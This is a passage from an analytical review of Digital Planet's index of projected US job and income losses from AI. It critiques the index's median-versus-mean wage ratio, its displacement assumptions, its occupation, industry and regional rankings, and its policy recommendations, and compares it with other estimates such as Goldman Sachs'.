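1. The discount reduces the job loss to 40.1% × 2/3 = 26.7%.
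2. The number of jobs lost is 26.7% × 50,000, or about 13,400.
3. The income lost is 13,400 × $70,000, or about $0.94 billion a year.

Digital Planet repeats this calculation for each occupation in each area and industry and adds up the results. It leaves out any entry missing either an employment count or a median wage. An occupation has the same percentage loss everywhere, so a programmer at a bank and one at a hospital face the same risk in the index.

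Digital Planet uses the median wage because a few very high earners can pull up the mean. It also says that AI mostly affects entry-level workers, who usually earn less than their occupation's median. If so, the median overstates the wages of the first jobs lost. The overstatement should be smaller in occupations that lose more than half their jobs, since those losses can't be limited to entry-level workers.

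### The income ratio and its flaw

Digital Planet also divides the projected percentage of income lost in an industry or place by the projected percentage of jobs lost. A ratio above 1 is supposed to mean that the lost jobs pay more than the average for that industry or place, and a ratio below 1 that they pay less.

The ratio is flawed because Digital Planet calculates lost income from median wages but total income from mean wages. In most occupations the mean is higher, because a few people earn far more than the rest. Suppose a sector has one occupation, with a median wage of $80,000 and a mean of $100,000, and loses 10% of its jobs. For every 100 workers, the lost income is 10 × $80,000 = $0.8 million and the total income is 100 × $100,000 = $10 million. The calculation therefore gives an 8% loss of income for a 10% loss of jobs, a ratio of 0.8. This makes it look as if the sector loses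 its lower-paid jobs, even though all its jobs are in the same occupation.

This undermines the report's claim that losses in finance and insurance are concentrated in lower-paid roles such as clerical and data-processing jobs. Digital Planet bases that claim on the sector's ratio of 0.89, but pay in finance is skewed. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2024 figures for the sector, accountants and auditors have a median wage of $87,980 and a mean of $101,580, while insurance sales agents have a median of $60,400 and a mean of $81,520. A company employing only accountants would have a ratio of 0.87 however many of them it lost, and a company employing only insurance agents would have a ratio of 0.74.

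If median wages across finance were 11% below mean wages, job losses spread evenly across occupations would produce the published ratio of 0.89. A larger gap would mean that losses fall more heavily on better-paid occupations. The ratio therefore doesn't show that AI threatens lower-paid finance staff most. It also can't show that losses fall on junior staff, because the index values every lost job in an occupation at the same median wage, whether a trainee or a department head held it.

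Ratios well above 1 are more reliable, since the flaw pushes the ratio down. Manufacturing has a ratio of 1.40, which Digital Planet attributes to losses in corporate and administrative jobs rather than on the factory floor. Consistent wage figures would probably raise that ratio. Using means for both lost and total income, or medians for both, would fix the flaw.

### Why income at risk is not lost household income

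Digital Planet describes the income from the lost jobs as a loss to households, and says the loss could reduce household income by 2% to 15%. That would be true only if nobody who lost a job earned anything afterwards. Many displaced workers find other work, though often at lower pay. When an employer leaves a vacancy unfilled, someone misses the chance to earn a wage, but nobody loses one they already had. Households also have income other than wages, so a 15% fall in total wages would be a smaller percentage of household income.

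The best recent evidence on what happens to displaced workers is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026). It covers people who lost jobs from 2023 to 2025 because their employer closed or moved, had too little work or abolished their position. Of the 3.3 million who had held the job for at least three years, 66.1% were working again in January 2026, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% were outside the labour force. Among those aged 25 to 54, 72.9% were working again, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64.

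Displaced workers were re-employed about as often as in the survey two years earlier, but fewer matched their old pay. Among people who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62%. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' table *Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs*, 27% had taken a pay cut of at least 20%, while 23% earned at least 20% more. These figures leave out people who found only part-time work or none, so they understate the harm to displaced workers as a group.

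The results are mixed for the kinds of work that the index ranks as most at risk. Re-employment among workers displaced from the information industry rose to 76.8%, above the overall rate. But among people displaced from professional and related occupations, the share still unemployed rose to 20.4%. The survey covers job losses from many causes, so neither figure measures the effect of AI.

*Too fast to adjust* (2026), a study of the speed of AI adoption, calculates that displaced workers keep just under 90% of their earlier pay on average once they are earning again. Young workers keep about 95%, prime-age workers 92% and older workers 74%.

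The income workers lose could be much smaller than the income the index counts as at risk. The Bureau found that 67.6% of all displaced workers, including those who had held their jobs for less than three years, were working again in January 2026. If those who had found work earned just under 90% of their old pay, displaced workers as a group were earning about 40% less than before. Applied to the index's $757 billion, that would be a loss of about $300 billion a year. This is a rough estimate based on a snapshot, since some people in the survey had lost their jobs a month earlier and others three years earlier.

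#### Longer-term losses

Finding a new job doesn't end a displaced worker's losses. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs study that followed more than 20,000 Americans from two generations. The bank's economists identified the occupations that technology had shrunk most in each decade since 1980 and tracked people who lost jobs in them. In the ten years after the job loss, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. They also took about a month longer to find a new job. The economists attribute the losses mainly to people moving into more routine work, because the technology that eliminated their jobs had also made their skills less valuable.

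Among workers displaced by technology, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost only about half as much as others. That is encouraging for many of the programmers and analysts in the index. But the workers who lost less adapted partly by moving into more analytical work, which may be harder if AI is also reducing demand for analysts.

Other studies conflict on whether education protects displaced workers' wages. Manning and Aguirre's *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* cites one study in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages and high-school dropouts lost 3%, and another in which more educated workers lost less. The next job also seems to matter a great deal. In a third study, workers who moved to jobs requiring more skill were earning as much within seven years as they would have otherwise, but those who moved to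 less skilled work never caught up.

The number of people looking for work at once could also change the outcome. About 7.4 million Americans lost jobs through displacement from 2023 to 2025, or 2.5 million a year. If all 9.3 million losses in the index's median scenario were layoffs, they would add 1.9 million a year if spread over five years, or 4.7 million a year if spread over two. Many of those workers would be looking for the same kinds of jobs, so a smaller share might find work than in the Bureau's survey, and their pay cuts could be larger.

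## Which occupations and industries rank highest

Writers and authors rank highest of the index's 784 occupations, with a projected job loss of 57% in the median scenario. Computer programmers and web and digital interface designers follow at 55% each. Search Engine Journal's *New AI Jobs Index Ranks 784 Occupations By Loss Risk* lists several more results, and Chakravorti (2026) gives those for management and financial analysts in *The prophet of the ‘Wired Belt’ says capitalism is finally eating itself*.

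| Selected occupations | Projected job loss |
|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 57% |
| Computer programmers | 55% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 55% |
| Editors | 54% |
| Web developers | 46% |
| Public relations specialists | 37% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 35% |
| News analysts, reporters and journalists | 35% |
| Management analysts | 31% |
| Financial analysts | 25% |
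| Roofers, orderlies and dishwashers | Under 1% |

Other occupations fall between these. Digital Planet also puts database architects, operations research analysts, statisticians, technical writers and mathematicians near the top.

The order of occupations is more reliable than the percentages. The 57% job loss for writers corresponds to losing about 65% of their tasks, with expertise unchanged. The same loss of tasks would eliminate 20% of writers' jobs if the coefficient on task quantity were at the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, and 77% if it were at the top. A different coefficient would move every occupation in the same direction, so it would change the order much less than the percentages. Differences of one or two percentage points still mean little, because the usage records are rough. For example, editors probably rank too high because people in many different jobs use chatbots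 to edit.

Writers and editors are near the top of this ranking but not among the 20 occupations most exposed to AI. Some coverage confused the two lists. Tangermann's *If Your Job Involves Using Your Brain* described web designers, web developers and database architects as the workers at highest risk, but that order comes from the exposure ranking.

Digital Planet also says more than a million workers who study, build or report on AI face job losses of 26% to 55%. The worker count presumably includes everyone in occupations such as programming and journalism, whether or not they work on AI.

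### Percentages and totals

An occupation can lose a large share of its jobs without adding much to total national job losses. Suppose one occupation employs 100,000 people and loses 55% of its jobs, while another employs 1.5 million and loses 25%. The first loses 55,000 jobs and the second 375,000.

Software developers, management analysts, and market research analysts and marketing specialists have the largest total income losses, because these occupations are both large and well paid. Jonas (2026) reports in *Massachusetts tops U.S. in AI job loss risk, Tufts report says* that more than 12,700 software developer jobs are at risk in Greater Boston alone. Jonas also lists customer service representatives among the highly vulnerable workers there, which seems to conflict with Chakravorti's comment that the people most at risk "are not warehouse workers or call center agents".

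Half of the projected job losses come from 26 occupations, and a quarter come from eight, which would lose an average of about 290,000 jobs each. Digital Planet concludes that governments and businesses can target their help very precisely.

Some of this concentration reflects the size of the occupations. A few employ millions of people and many employ only a few thousand, so a short list of occupations would account for a large share of the losses even if every occupation were cut by the same percentage. A fairer test would compare the 26 occupations' share of job losses with their share of employment, which Digital Planet doesn't report. The other half of the losses averages about 6,100 jobs in each of the remaining 758 occupations, and a retraining scheme limited to the 26 would miss those workers.

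### Historians and the 67% figure

Some accounts put historians first instead of writers. WrittenlyHub's *Tufts University Study Shows Content Professionals Among Most at Risk from AI*, for example, charts displacement risk at 67% for historians and 57% for writers, although its text describes the historians' figure correctly. The 67% is the share of historians' tasks that AI will automate, according to the Fletcher School, while the 57% is the share of writers' jobs lost.

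Historians probably score high partly because of the Copilot records, which supply half of the index's usage data. In the list Fortune published from Microsoft's study of those records, historians ranked second among the occupations most affected by generative AI, behind interpreters and translators.

If historians lose 67% of their task quantity and the expertise required stays the same, the employment formula gives a job loss of 58%, which would put them just above writers. Since writers rank first, something must have lowered the historians' result. AI may take over the harder tasks and leave easier ones, which would reduce the projected loss. The discount for physical work is another possible explanation. If historians' ratings for handling objects or standing were high enough to trigger the smallest discount, their projected loss would fall from 58% to 39%.

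### Tipping-point occupations

Digital Planet identifies 33 "tipping point" occupations, with 4.9 million workers, in which the projected job loss is under 10% if AI adoption accelerates slowly but over 40% if it accelerates quickly. These percentages presumably come from the same slow and fast paths as the totals of 2.7 million and 19.5 million jobs. The Fletcher School's announcement doesn't name the 33 occupations.

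Total job losses on the fast path are 7.2 times those on the slow path, which gives a rough minimum for the distance between the two paths along the S-shaped curve. Moving one unit along the curve multiplies the automated share of a task by at most 2.7, and job losses grow no faster than task losses if expertise stays the same. If the paths differ only in the time progression, they must therefore be at least about two units apart.

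The table shows how this affects three invented occupations. It uses paths three units apart and assumes that every task in an occupation starts at the same level of automation, with no change in expertise and no discount for physical work.

| Automated today | Job loss, progression of 3.5 | Job loss, progression of 5 | Job loss, progression of 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.2% | 8% | 26% | 52% |
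| 1.2% | 31% | 57% | 68% |

Tipping-point occupations are the ones whose job losses depend most on the speed of adoption, although Tangermann described them as the ones at the highest risk. Only the middle occupation in the table is one of them. The occupation in the bottom row loses many jobs on any adoption path, and the one in the top row keeps most of its jobs.

Errors in the usage records also matter most for them. If the middle occupation's true starting level were 0.1% instead of 0.2%, its job loss in the median scenario would be 16% instead of 26%.

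The 33 occupations that meet Digital Planet's definition of a tipping point account for only a small part of the difference in job losses between the slow and fast paths. They lose at least 1.5 million more jobs on the fast path, or about 9% of the total difference of 16.8 million. Even if they lost 73% of their jobs on the fast path, the most the formula allows with unchanged expertise, they would account for only about a fifth of the difference.

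### Industries

Because an occupation has the same projected loss in every industry, a sector's rank depends only on its mix of occupations. The information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting and software companies, ranks first because so many of its employees work in occupations with high projected losses.

The table gives the median scenario for 14 of the 20 sectors. The last column is each sector's approximate average pay, calculated from Digital Planet's figures for lost jobs, lost income and the ratio between them.

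| Sector | Share of jobs lost | Jobs lost | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 18.3% | 522,000 | $113,000 |
| Finance and insurance | 16.5% | 1.0 million | $100,000 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 15.6% | 1.7 million | $105,000 |
| Management of companies (mostly head offices) | 14.1% | 390,000 | $112,000 |
| Education | 8.3% | 1.1 million | $66,000 |
| Government, except schools and hospitals | 7.8% | 757,000 | $78,000 |
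| Administrative, support and waste services | 5.3% | 467,000 | $55,000 |
| Manufacturing | 4.3% | 534,000 | $67,000 |
| Retail | 3.8% | 596,000 | $44,000 |
| Health care and social assistance | 3.6% | 819,000 | $66,000 |
| Mining, oil and gas | 3.5% | 20,000 | $79,000 |
| Construction | 2.9% | 237,000 | $71,000 |
| Transportation and warehousing | 2.3% | 165,000 | $60,000 |
| Accommodation and food services | 0.6% | 84,000 | $38,000 |

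The four sectors at the top employ about 15% of the workers in the index but account for 39% of the job losses. Large sectors with low percentages still lose many jobs. Health care and retail, for example, each lose more than the information sector does. Digital Planet labels these figures "net job loss", although it doesn't subtract any jobs that AI might create.

### The "AI-proof" 38%

Digital Planet calls 38% of American workers, about 57 million people, "AI-proof". If almost none of them lose their jobs, about 10% of the remaining workers would have to lose theirs to reach the total of 9.3 million job losses. The Fletcher School describes the AI-proof jobs as the country's lowest-paid and summarises the finding as "The Safe Zone Is the Near-Poverty Zone", but doesn't give their average pay.

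The sector figures only partly support this. Accommodation and food services has the lowest projected job loss and the lowest average pay in the table. But construction and mining would lose less than 4% of their jobs, and both pay more than the average of roughly $66,000 across all jobs in the index. Sector averages include managers and office staff, so they don't show exactly what the safest workers earn.

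The discount for physical work also lowers the estimated risk for some very well-paid people, because it covers controlling machines as well as lifting and carrying. Digital Planet's *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology* lists nuclear reactor operators, anaesthesiologists and ophthalmologists among the occupations for which controlling machines is important. So although many low-paid workers have little to fear from chatbots, low risk is not limited to low-paid jobs.

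### Does augmentation lead to displacement?

Digital Planet calls AI's promise of higher productivity "a displacement pipeline", because firms whose staff get more done with AI need fewer new hires. It bases this on the correlation between augmentation and projected job loss. It also expects finance professionals, teachers, creative workers, accountants and lawyers to be at risk next.

The argument may be right, but the correlation doesn't support it, because the index doesn't use augmentation to calculate job losses. The Claude part of the score counts only conversations in which people handed a task over to Claude, not those in which they got help doing it themselves.

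#### Why the two measures rise together

The most likely explanation for the correlation is that people use Claude much more for some tasks than for others. The following example uses invented numbers.

| Task | Conversations | Share automated | Automated conversations | Augmented conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Drafting contracts | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 |
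| Scheduling repairs | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 |

Writing code has the most automated conversations and the most augmented ones because people bring it to Claude most often, but people writing code are the least likely to hand over the whole task.

Digital Planet doesn't explain how it calculates the share of an occupation's tasks that AI augments. If that share depends on the number of conversations, a positive correlation is almost inevitable. If it depends only on the proportion of conversations that count as augmentation, tasks missing from the Claude data could still produce one. Manual occupations have many such tasks, so they would tend to score lower than office occupations on both measures.

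A better test would compare occupations that use Claude equally often, and it would probably reverse the result in the index. Suppose two tasks each have 1,000 conversations, and people use Claude to automate the first task in 700 of them and the second in 300. The second task is more augmented, gets a lower automation score, and so contributes less to projected job losses.

Chakravorti told Jonas that the occupations with the greatest productivity gains also face the greatest job risk. But the index doesn't measure productivity. For example, asking Claude to explain a statistical method counts as augmentation whether it saves or wastes the analyst's time.

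#### Fewer staff or more output

Whether augmentation reduces employment depends largely on how much more customers buy when the work gets cheaper. For example, AI might let each copywriter produce twice as much, and the price of copy might fall by half. If customers then buy the same amount as before, half the copywriters' jobs disappear. If they buy 50% more, a quarter disappear. If they buy twice as much, employment stays the same, and if they buy three times as much, it grows by half.

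OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) suggests that lower costs could increase demand enough for employment in an industry to grow. It adds that people may remain essential where customers want to deal with a person or an institution needs someone to be accountable. OpenAI sells AI to employers and benefits if people believe this, but the economic point is sound. Digital Planet's explanation works best where demand has a natural limit. A company needs only one set of annual accounts however cheap accounting becomes, but it might commission far more software if software cost less.

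The formula behind the index doesn't resolve this question. Autor and Thompson's theory assumes that Digital Planet's mechanism doesn't occur, and their historical data show only the average customer response to lower prices across occupations.

Employment records offer a more direct test, and the early evidence supports distinguishing automation from augmentation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, and found that employment changes were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augments it. If augmentation were already displacing workers on a similar scale, heavily augmented occupations should have shown similar changes. The data end in September 2025, so they can't rule out a slower effect from augmentation.

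Employers might also keep their staff and pay them less. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, compared occupations with high and low Claude use from 2015 to 2025. It found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in the high-use occupations declined by 6.7% after 2023. The decline was concentrated among low earners, with no significant effect on top earners. The index holds pay constant, so it would not capture this kind of harm.

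## Which places are most at risk, and what the authors ask of governments

Digital Planet ranks places as it does industries, by their mix of occupations, because a given occupation has the same projected loss everywhere. If a fifth of an area's workers are in occupations that lose 30% of their jobs, and the rest are in occupations that lose 3%, the area loses 8.4% of its jobs. If only 8% of its workers were in the first group, it would lose 5.2%.

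The calculation therefore can't account for a local employer that adopts AI early, a state law that restricts it, or a region whose programmers do harder work than most. These differences can raise or lower a place's risk. Firms in San Jose will probably adopt AI sooner than firms elsewhere, but some of them also build it and may want more programmers.

Other rankings put the same places on top. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, scores metropolitan areas from about 40 to 60 for exposure to generative AI. San Jose comes first with 59, followed by Seattle, Washington, D.C., San Francisco and Austin. The agreement is weak confirmation because Indeed's score also reflects only the local mix of jobs, and any method that rates software work as highly exposed will put these places near the top.

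### The most and least affected places

The San Jose area, which covers much of Silicon Valley, has the highest projected loss of any metropolitan area, at 9.9% of jobs compared with about 6% nationally. The District of Columbia would lose 11.3%, more than any state. The table lists some of the places Digital Planet names, not always in rank order.

| | Largest share of jobs lost | Largest number of jobs lost | Among the least affected |
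|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan areas | San Jose, Washington, Durham, San Francisco, Seattle | New York, Los Angeles, Washington, Chicago, Dallas | Guayama (Puerto Rico), Eagle Pass (Texas), Kokomo (Indiana), Enid (Oklahoma) |
| States and the District of Columbia | District of Columbia, Massachusetts, Virginia, Maryland, Washington, Colorado | California, Texas, New York, Florida, Illinois | Wyoming, Mississippi, Louisiana (by share of jobs) |

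The District looks extreme partly because the index compares a city centre, without its suburbs, with whole states. The employment survey also counts jobs by where people work, so many of the people who would lose jobs in the District live in Maryland or Virginia.

The 25 metropolitan areas with the highest share of jobs at risk include university towns such as Durham-Chapel Hill, Boulder, Ann Arbor, Ithaca and Madison. Chakravorti points out that Lexington Park, a Maryland town that depends on defence contracting, ranks above both San Francisco and Boston.

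Digital Planet says a smaller workforce "amplifies the percentage impact" in such towns. This is a mistake, since a small town and a large city with the same mix of jobs would lose the same percentage. A small area can have a more unusual mix, because one university or military contractor may employ much of its workforce. That would also explain why small areas fill the bottom of the ranking.

Four of the smaller cities Digital Planet lists as high-risk (Trenton, Tallahassee, Olympia and Madison) are state capitals. Their figures are less convincing than San Jose's because budgets and politics help determine how many people governments employ. The index sets legislators' job losses to zero for a similar reason but treats the civil servants who work for them like other workers.

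The total number of jobs each place is projected to lose mostly reflects its size. New York would lose more than 600,000 jobs, about 6.5% of the national total. Four in ten of the losses are in California, Texas, New York, Florida and Illinois, but these states also have about 37% of the country's population. Income losses may be more concentrated. Chakravorti says ten metropolitan areas account for 38% of them, although he doesn't give those areas' share of national pay for comparison. Of the 25 largest metropolitan areas, San Antonio, Riverside-San Bernardino, St. Louis and Orlando are among the least affected.

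### The "Wired Belt" and the Rust Belt

Chakravorti argues that the Wired Belt's technology hubs and university towns could decline as the Rust Belt did. In Fortune's *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026), he says that 14 "knowledge-driven metros" face 3.6 times the job loss and more than five times the income loss of traditional manufacturing areas. These figures seem to compare the index's projected AI losses for the two groups, since it has no data on the Rust Belt's past losses.

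Chakravorti doesn't say whether the 3.6 compares percentages or numbers of jobs, but it almost certainly compares numbers. The index projects that no metropolitan area will lose more than 9.9% of its jobs, so if the Wired Belt's average percentage loss were 3.6 times the Rust Belt's, the Rust Belt's would be below 2.8%. That is implausible, because the index projects losses of 4.3% in manufacturing and nearly 4% in both retail and health care. If the ratio does compare numbers of jobs, much of it reflects size, since a group that includes New York would lose more jobs than a group of mid-sized industrial cities even if AI affected both equally.

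If the Wired Belt loses 3.6 times as many jobs and 5.2 times as much income, the average job lost there pays about 44% more.

#### How the two might adjust

Many factory towns depended on a single industry, so people had few other local employers to turn to when the plants closed. New York and Boston have a much wider range of employers, though San Jose relies more heavily on technology. The workers also differ. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, by Manning and Aguirre, found that workers in the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be better able to adapt.

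The same places may also gain many of the new jobs. Brookings Metro, part of the Brookings Institution think tank, rated metropolitan areas on 14 measures of readiness for AI, such as talent and business adoption, according to the business magazine Site Selection. Only San Francisco and Silicon Valley received the top grade. The next group included New York, Boston, Washington, Seattle, Austin and Ann Arbor, all of which Digital Planet lists as at risk.

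Chakravorti expects new jobs to appear elsewhere. He cites the car industry, which created jobs in Detroit but destroyed carriage-making in Cincinnati and in Amesbury, Massachusetts. The comparison fits Lexington Park better than San Jose, because San Jose already has many of the companies that build AI.

Workers could also adapt better than the places they leave. A programmer who moves from Boston to Columbus may do well, but Boston loses a taxpayer and a customer. Chakravorti advises companies to expand their workforces in cheaper, less vulnerable cities, including Columbus, Nashville and Pittsburgh. If many companies followed this advice, they would add to the Wired Belt's losses.

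The index also leaves out knock-on effects. It counts an analyst who loses a job to AI but not a barista whose café then closes for lack of customers, so it could understate the damage to places that lose many well-paid jobs.

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, draws a more hopeful lesson from the "China shock", the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports. He argues, Angelo reports, that cheaper Chinese parts made American manufacturers more productive and helped raise their real output by 50% between 2001 and 2024. Slok expects AI to bring similar gains. But national output can grow while the towns that lost the jobs stay poor, which is what concerns Chakravorti.

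#### The swing-state argument

In the Financial Times essay *America’s coming revolt is in the ‘wired belt’*, Chakravorti predicts a political backlash from white-collar workers. He says that seven swing states account for a sixth of vulnerable jobs and $119.5 billion in income, and that angry suburban professionals could decide close elections there. He adds that writers, programmers and marketers have the skills to organise.

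The seven states usually called swing states in 2024 have about a sixth of the vulnerable jobs and 16% of the income at risk, both slightly less than their share of the country's population, which is about 18%. The swing-state argument works only because a few thousand votes can decide these states, which would be true of any issue.

The index can't show that the suburbs are especially vulnerable either. Chakravorti names Bucks County, Pennsylvania, and Gwinnett County, Georgia, but the index covers whole metropolitan areas and counts people by where they work, not where they live and vote. He also told Angelo, in *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt* (2026), that the threat of job loss should be enough to make people act, so his prediction doesn't depend on the projected losses coming true.

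In the essay, Chakravorti suggested that these voters could turn out in large numbers in the 2026 midterms and be decisive by 2028. The index doesn't seem to have featured in the midterm campaign.

### Do vulnerable states legislate more on AI?

Digital Planet says the states most at risk legislate four times as much on AI as the safest states. It concludes that this puts them on course for a clash with the federal government, which wants to limit state AI laws.

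The count includes bills that legislators only proposed. It draws on the *State-level Digital Transformation Policy Tracker*, in which Georgetown University's Digital Service Network collects bills containing the words "artificial intelligence". The tracker lists 1,765 bills introduced since 2019, of which states had enacted 202, or 11%.

According to the appendix to the report, Digital Planet counts three kinds of bill:

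- bills that regulate how state agencies use AI;
- bills on automated decisions, particularly in benefits and other human services;
- bills that create a chief AI officer or a similar role.

None of these is mainly about protecting private-sector workers from AI, so the count is poor evidence that states are responding to the threat of job losses. Digital Planet also doesn't say how many states it put in each group, or whether it adjusted for some legislatures introducing more bills on every subject.

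States rank differently by laws passed than by bills introduced. Brookings found that New York introduced the most AI legislation in 2025, but Texas passed the most. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) ranked California first for active AI bills and 12th for bills signed into law. Of the 219 bills signed into law, 62% came from states that Donald Trump won in 2024. Many AI bills do little to regulate companies, and some only set up a task force or provide money, so even a count of laws is a poor measure of how strictly a state regulates AI.

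Wealth and politics may explain much of the pattern. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 state bills to find which combinations of conditions went with high or low legislative activity. Two combinations went with many bills: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a younger population, and high income with a Democratic governor. Four of the five states that the index ranks as most vulnerable fit at least one of these: Maryland and Washington fit both, Virginia fits the first, and Massachusetts fits the second. The fifth, Colorado, was among the high-income states with many bills on AI governance.

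The size of the technology industry is another possible cause. A state with many software companies will have more jobs at risk in the index, and its legislators will hear more about AI from companies, workers and campaigners. Tech Policy Press adds that legislatures that are more professional have the expertise to write laws on new technology.

Denford and colleagues didn't test whether projected job losses affect legislation, so worry about jobs could still influence it. A better test would compare states with similar wealth, politics and legislatures but different projected losses.

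### What Digital Planet recommends

The report makes recommendations to governments, technologists, businesses and civil society. Those to governments fall mainly under income support, better data and retraining.

#### Unemployment and wage insurance

Digital Planet wants unemployment insurance to cover more gig, contract and part-time workers. It also proposes wage insurance for people displaced by AI, modelled on the foreign-trade scheme that Autor and Thompson cite. Finally, it proposes expanding the Earned Income Tax Credit, a tax benefit for people with low earnings, to help workers whose hours or pay fall because of automation.

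The index offers limited support for the three proposals, though there are good arguments for all of them. It leaves out the self-employed, so it can't show how many freelancers AI threatens. The jobs projected to disappear pay about $81,000 on average, well above what most recipients of the tax credit earn. Wage insurance fits the findings better, although a government would have to decide how much to pay people who move from a high salary to a lower but still good one.

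These schemes help people who have already had a job, but Digital Planet expects much of the displacement to come through reduced hiring, often at entry level first. A graduate who never gets a first job as an analyst has no previous wage to insure and may not qualify for unemployment benefits.

#### Better data

Digital Planet recommends adding questions about AI to federal surveys of households and employers. The questions would cover whether AI automates or assists with tasks, and how wages, hours and duties have changed. Digital Planet also wants listed companies and public agencies to report layoffs, new hiring and reduced hiring that result from AI.

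Of the recommendations, this one follows most directly from the index's weaknesses, because better records could replace several of its assumptions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), but these measure exposure and don't count the jobs that AI creates or destroys.

Company reports would be hard to interpret, since a firm may cut staff because of AI, weak sales and high interest rates all at once. Digital Planet cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who argues that some firms blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. A firm worried about its reputation might instead blame other causes for layoffs that were due to AI. If firms reported their total hiring and layoffs by occupation, along with how they use AI, researchers could estimate the connection themselves.

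#### Retraining tied to AI incentives

Digital Planet proposes training grants for businesses that adopt AI, if they retrain workers in exposed jobs and keep them employed during the training. It cites a Missouri law and a Minnesota grant programme as models. The condition would protect workers only until the training ends, and it wouldn't apply to firms that adopt AI without a grant.

Chakravorti has since become more doubtful about retraining. According to Digital Planet's August dispatch, he told CNBC that traditional upskilling can't keep up with AI, and argued in Foreign Policy that workers need new skills before AI reaches their jobs. He also supports an "AI dividend" to share the gains from higher productivity. One possible policy he lists in his Financial Times essay is a modest levy on those gains, paid into accounts for displaced workers.

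#### States and businesses

The report urges states to keep passing worker protections despite federal pressure, and to set up "AI Workforce Transformation Groups" to assess which industries are exposed. Cities can use their purchasing power. For example, San José's GovAI Coalition, a partnership of more than 150 public agencies, has developed shared rules that require vendors to disclose how their AI systems work.

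Digital Planet says businesses should adopt AI as "augmentation first, not replacement". This advice is hard to reconcile with its warning that augmentation is a "displacement pipeline". If the warning is right, helping employees work faster will also lead to job losses.

### The legal setting

The federal bill closest to these proposals is the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced in November 2025. It would make large companies and federal agencies report layoffs linked to AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025).

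The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill's page on wtfvote.us, a site that tracks legislation, lists no later action. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one. It was one of six bills on AI's effects on the workforce that members of Congress introduced in the year to mid-March 2026, according to *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* by the research organisation GovAI.

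State bills are also unlikely to become law. Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, studied 1,419 AI bills from 2017 to 2026 and found that most never reached a floor vote. Referral to a specialist committee was the main obstacle to a vote, and bipartisan support was decisive for becoming law.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 is another obstacle. It directs the attorney general to challenge state laws that the administration thinks hold back American AI, and threatens to withhold federal broadband money from states that proceed with such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so states can keep enforcing theirs unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. Congress had already shown little interest in overriding state laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

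The order probably affects Digital Planet's main recommendations less than it affects state rules on AI companies, because unemployment insurance, wage insurance and training grants don't regulate AI systems. State laws that make companies disclose AI-related job losses would be more open to challenge, and the threat of losing federal money could discourage states from passing them.

### How people have received and used the index

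Most coverage repeated the headline findings. GlobeSt (2026), a property news site, reported the risk to university cities and distinguished places with high percentages from those with large totals. A Georgia television station covered the report in June, in Gibson's *Report says more than 9 million U.S. jobs vulnerable to AI* (2026). Digital Planet's dispatches also list coverage in The Chronicle of Higher Education and other outlets.

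Chakravorti, the index's most active promoter, wrote in Fortune in May that he built it because he believed the threat was real and the geography mattered, and that "the data confirmed both". The index can't confirm either, because the extent of automation is one of its assumptions, and its geographic differences come from where people in each occupation worked in May 2024.

The clearest example of a government using the index is the Maryland comptroller's dashboard, which has the same limits as the index's local figures. It can show which parts of Maryland have many workers in vulnerable occupations, but not whether Maryland's employers are replacing them faster or slower than employers elsewhere.

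As of December 2026, no economist seems to have published a detailed critique of the index. Slok uses the China shock to challenge the pessimistic conclusion, but he doesn't examine the calculation. The lack of criticism is weak evidence that the method is sound, since economists may not have studied it. Most news stories give the 9.3 million figure without mentioning that it depends on an assumed 25% starting point and a five-unit projection.

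## How other estimates of AI job loss compare

Other estimates of the share of American jobs at risk from AI and automation range from a few per cent to almost half. Much of the gap arises because the studies count different things, such as jobs lost, workers who have to change jobs, or work that AI could do.

### Goldman Sachs

The estimate that looks most like the index's is from Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), which put displacement at 6–7% of the US workforce, with a range of 3% to 14% under other assumptions. In the bank's base case, widespread adoption takes about ten years.

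The bank's economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong start from the whole economy instead of individual tasks. They assume that full adoption of AI will raise labour productivity by 15%, then estimate job loss from its historical relationship to technology-driven productivity gains. According to Fortune (2026), they also estimate that AI could automate 25% of work hours, so they expect far less displacement than is technically possible.

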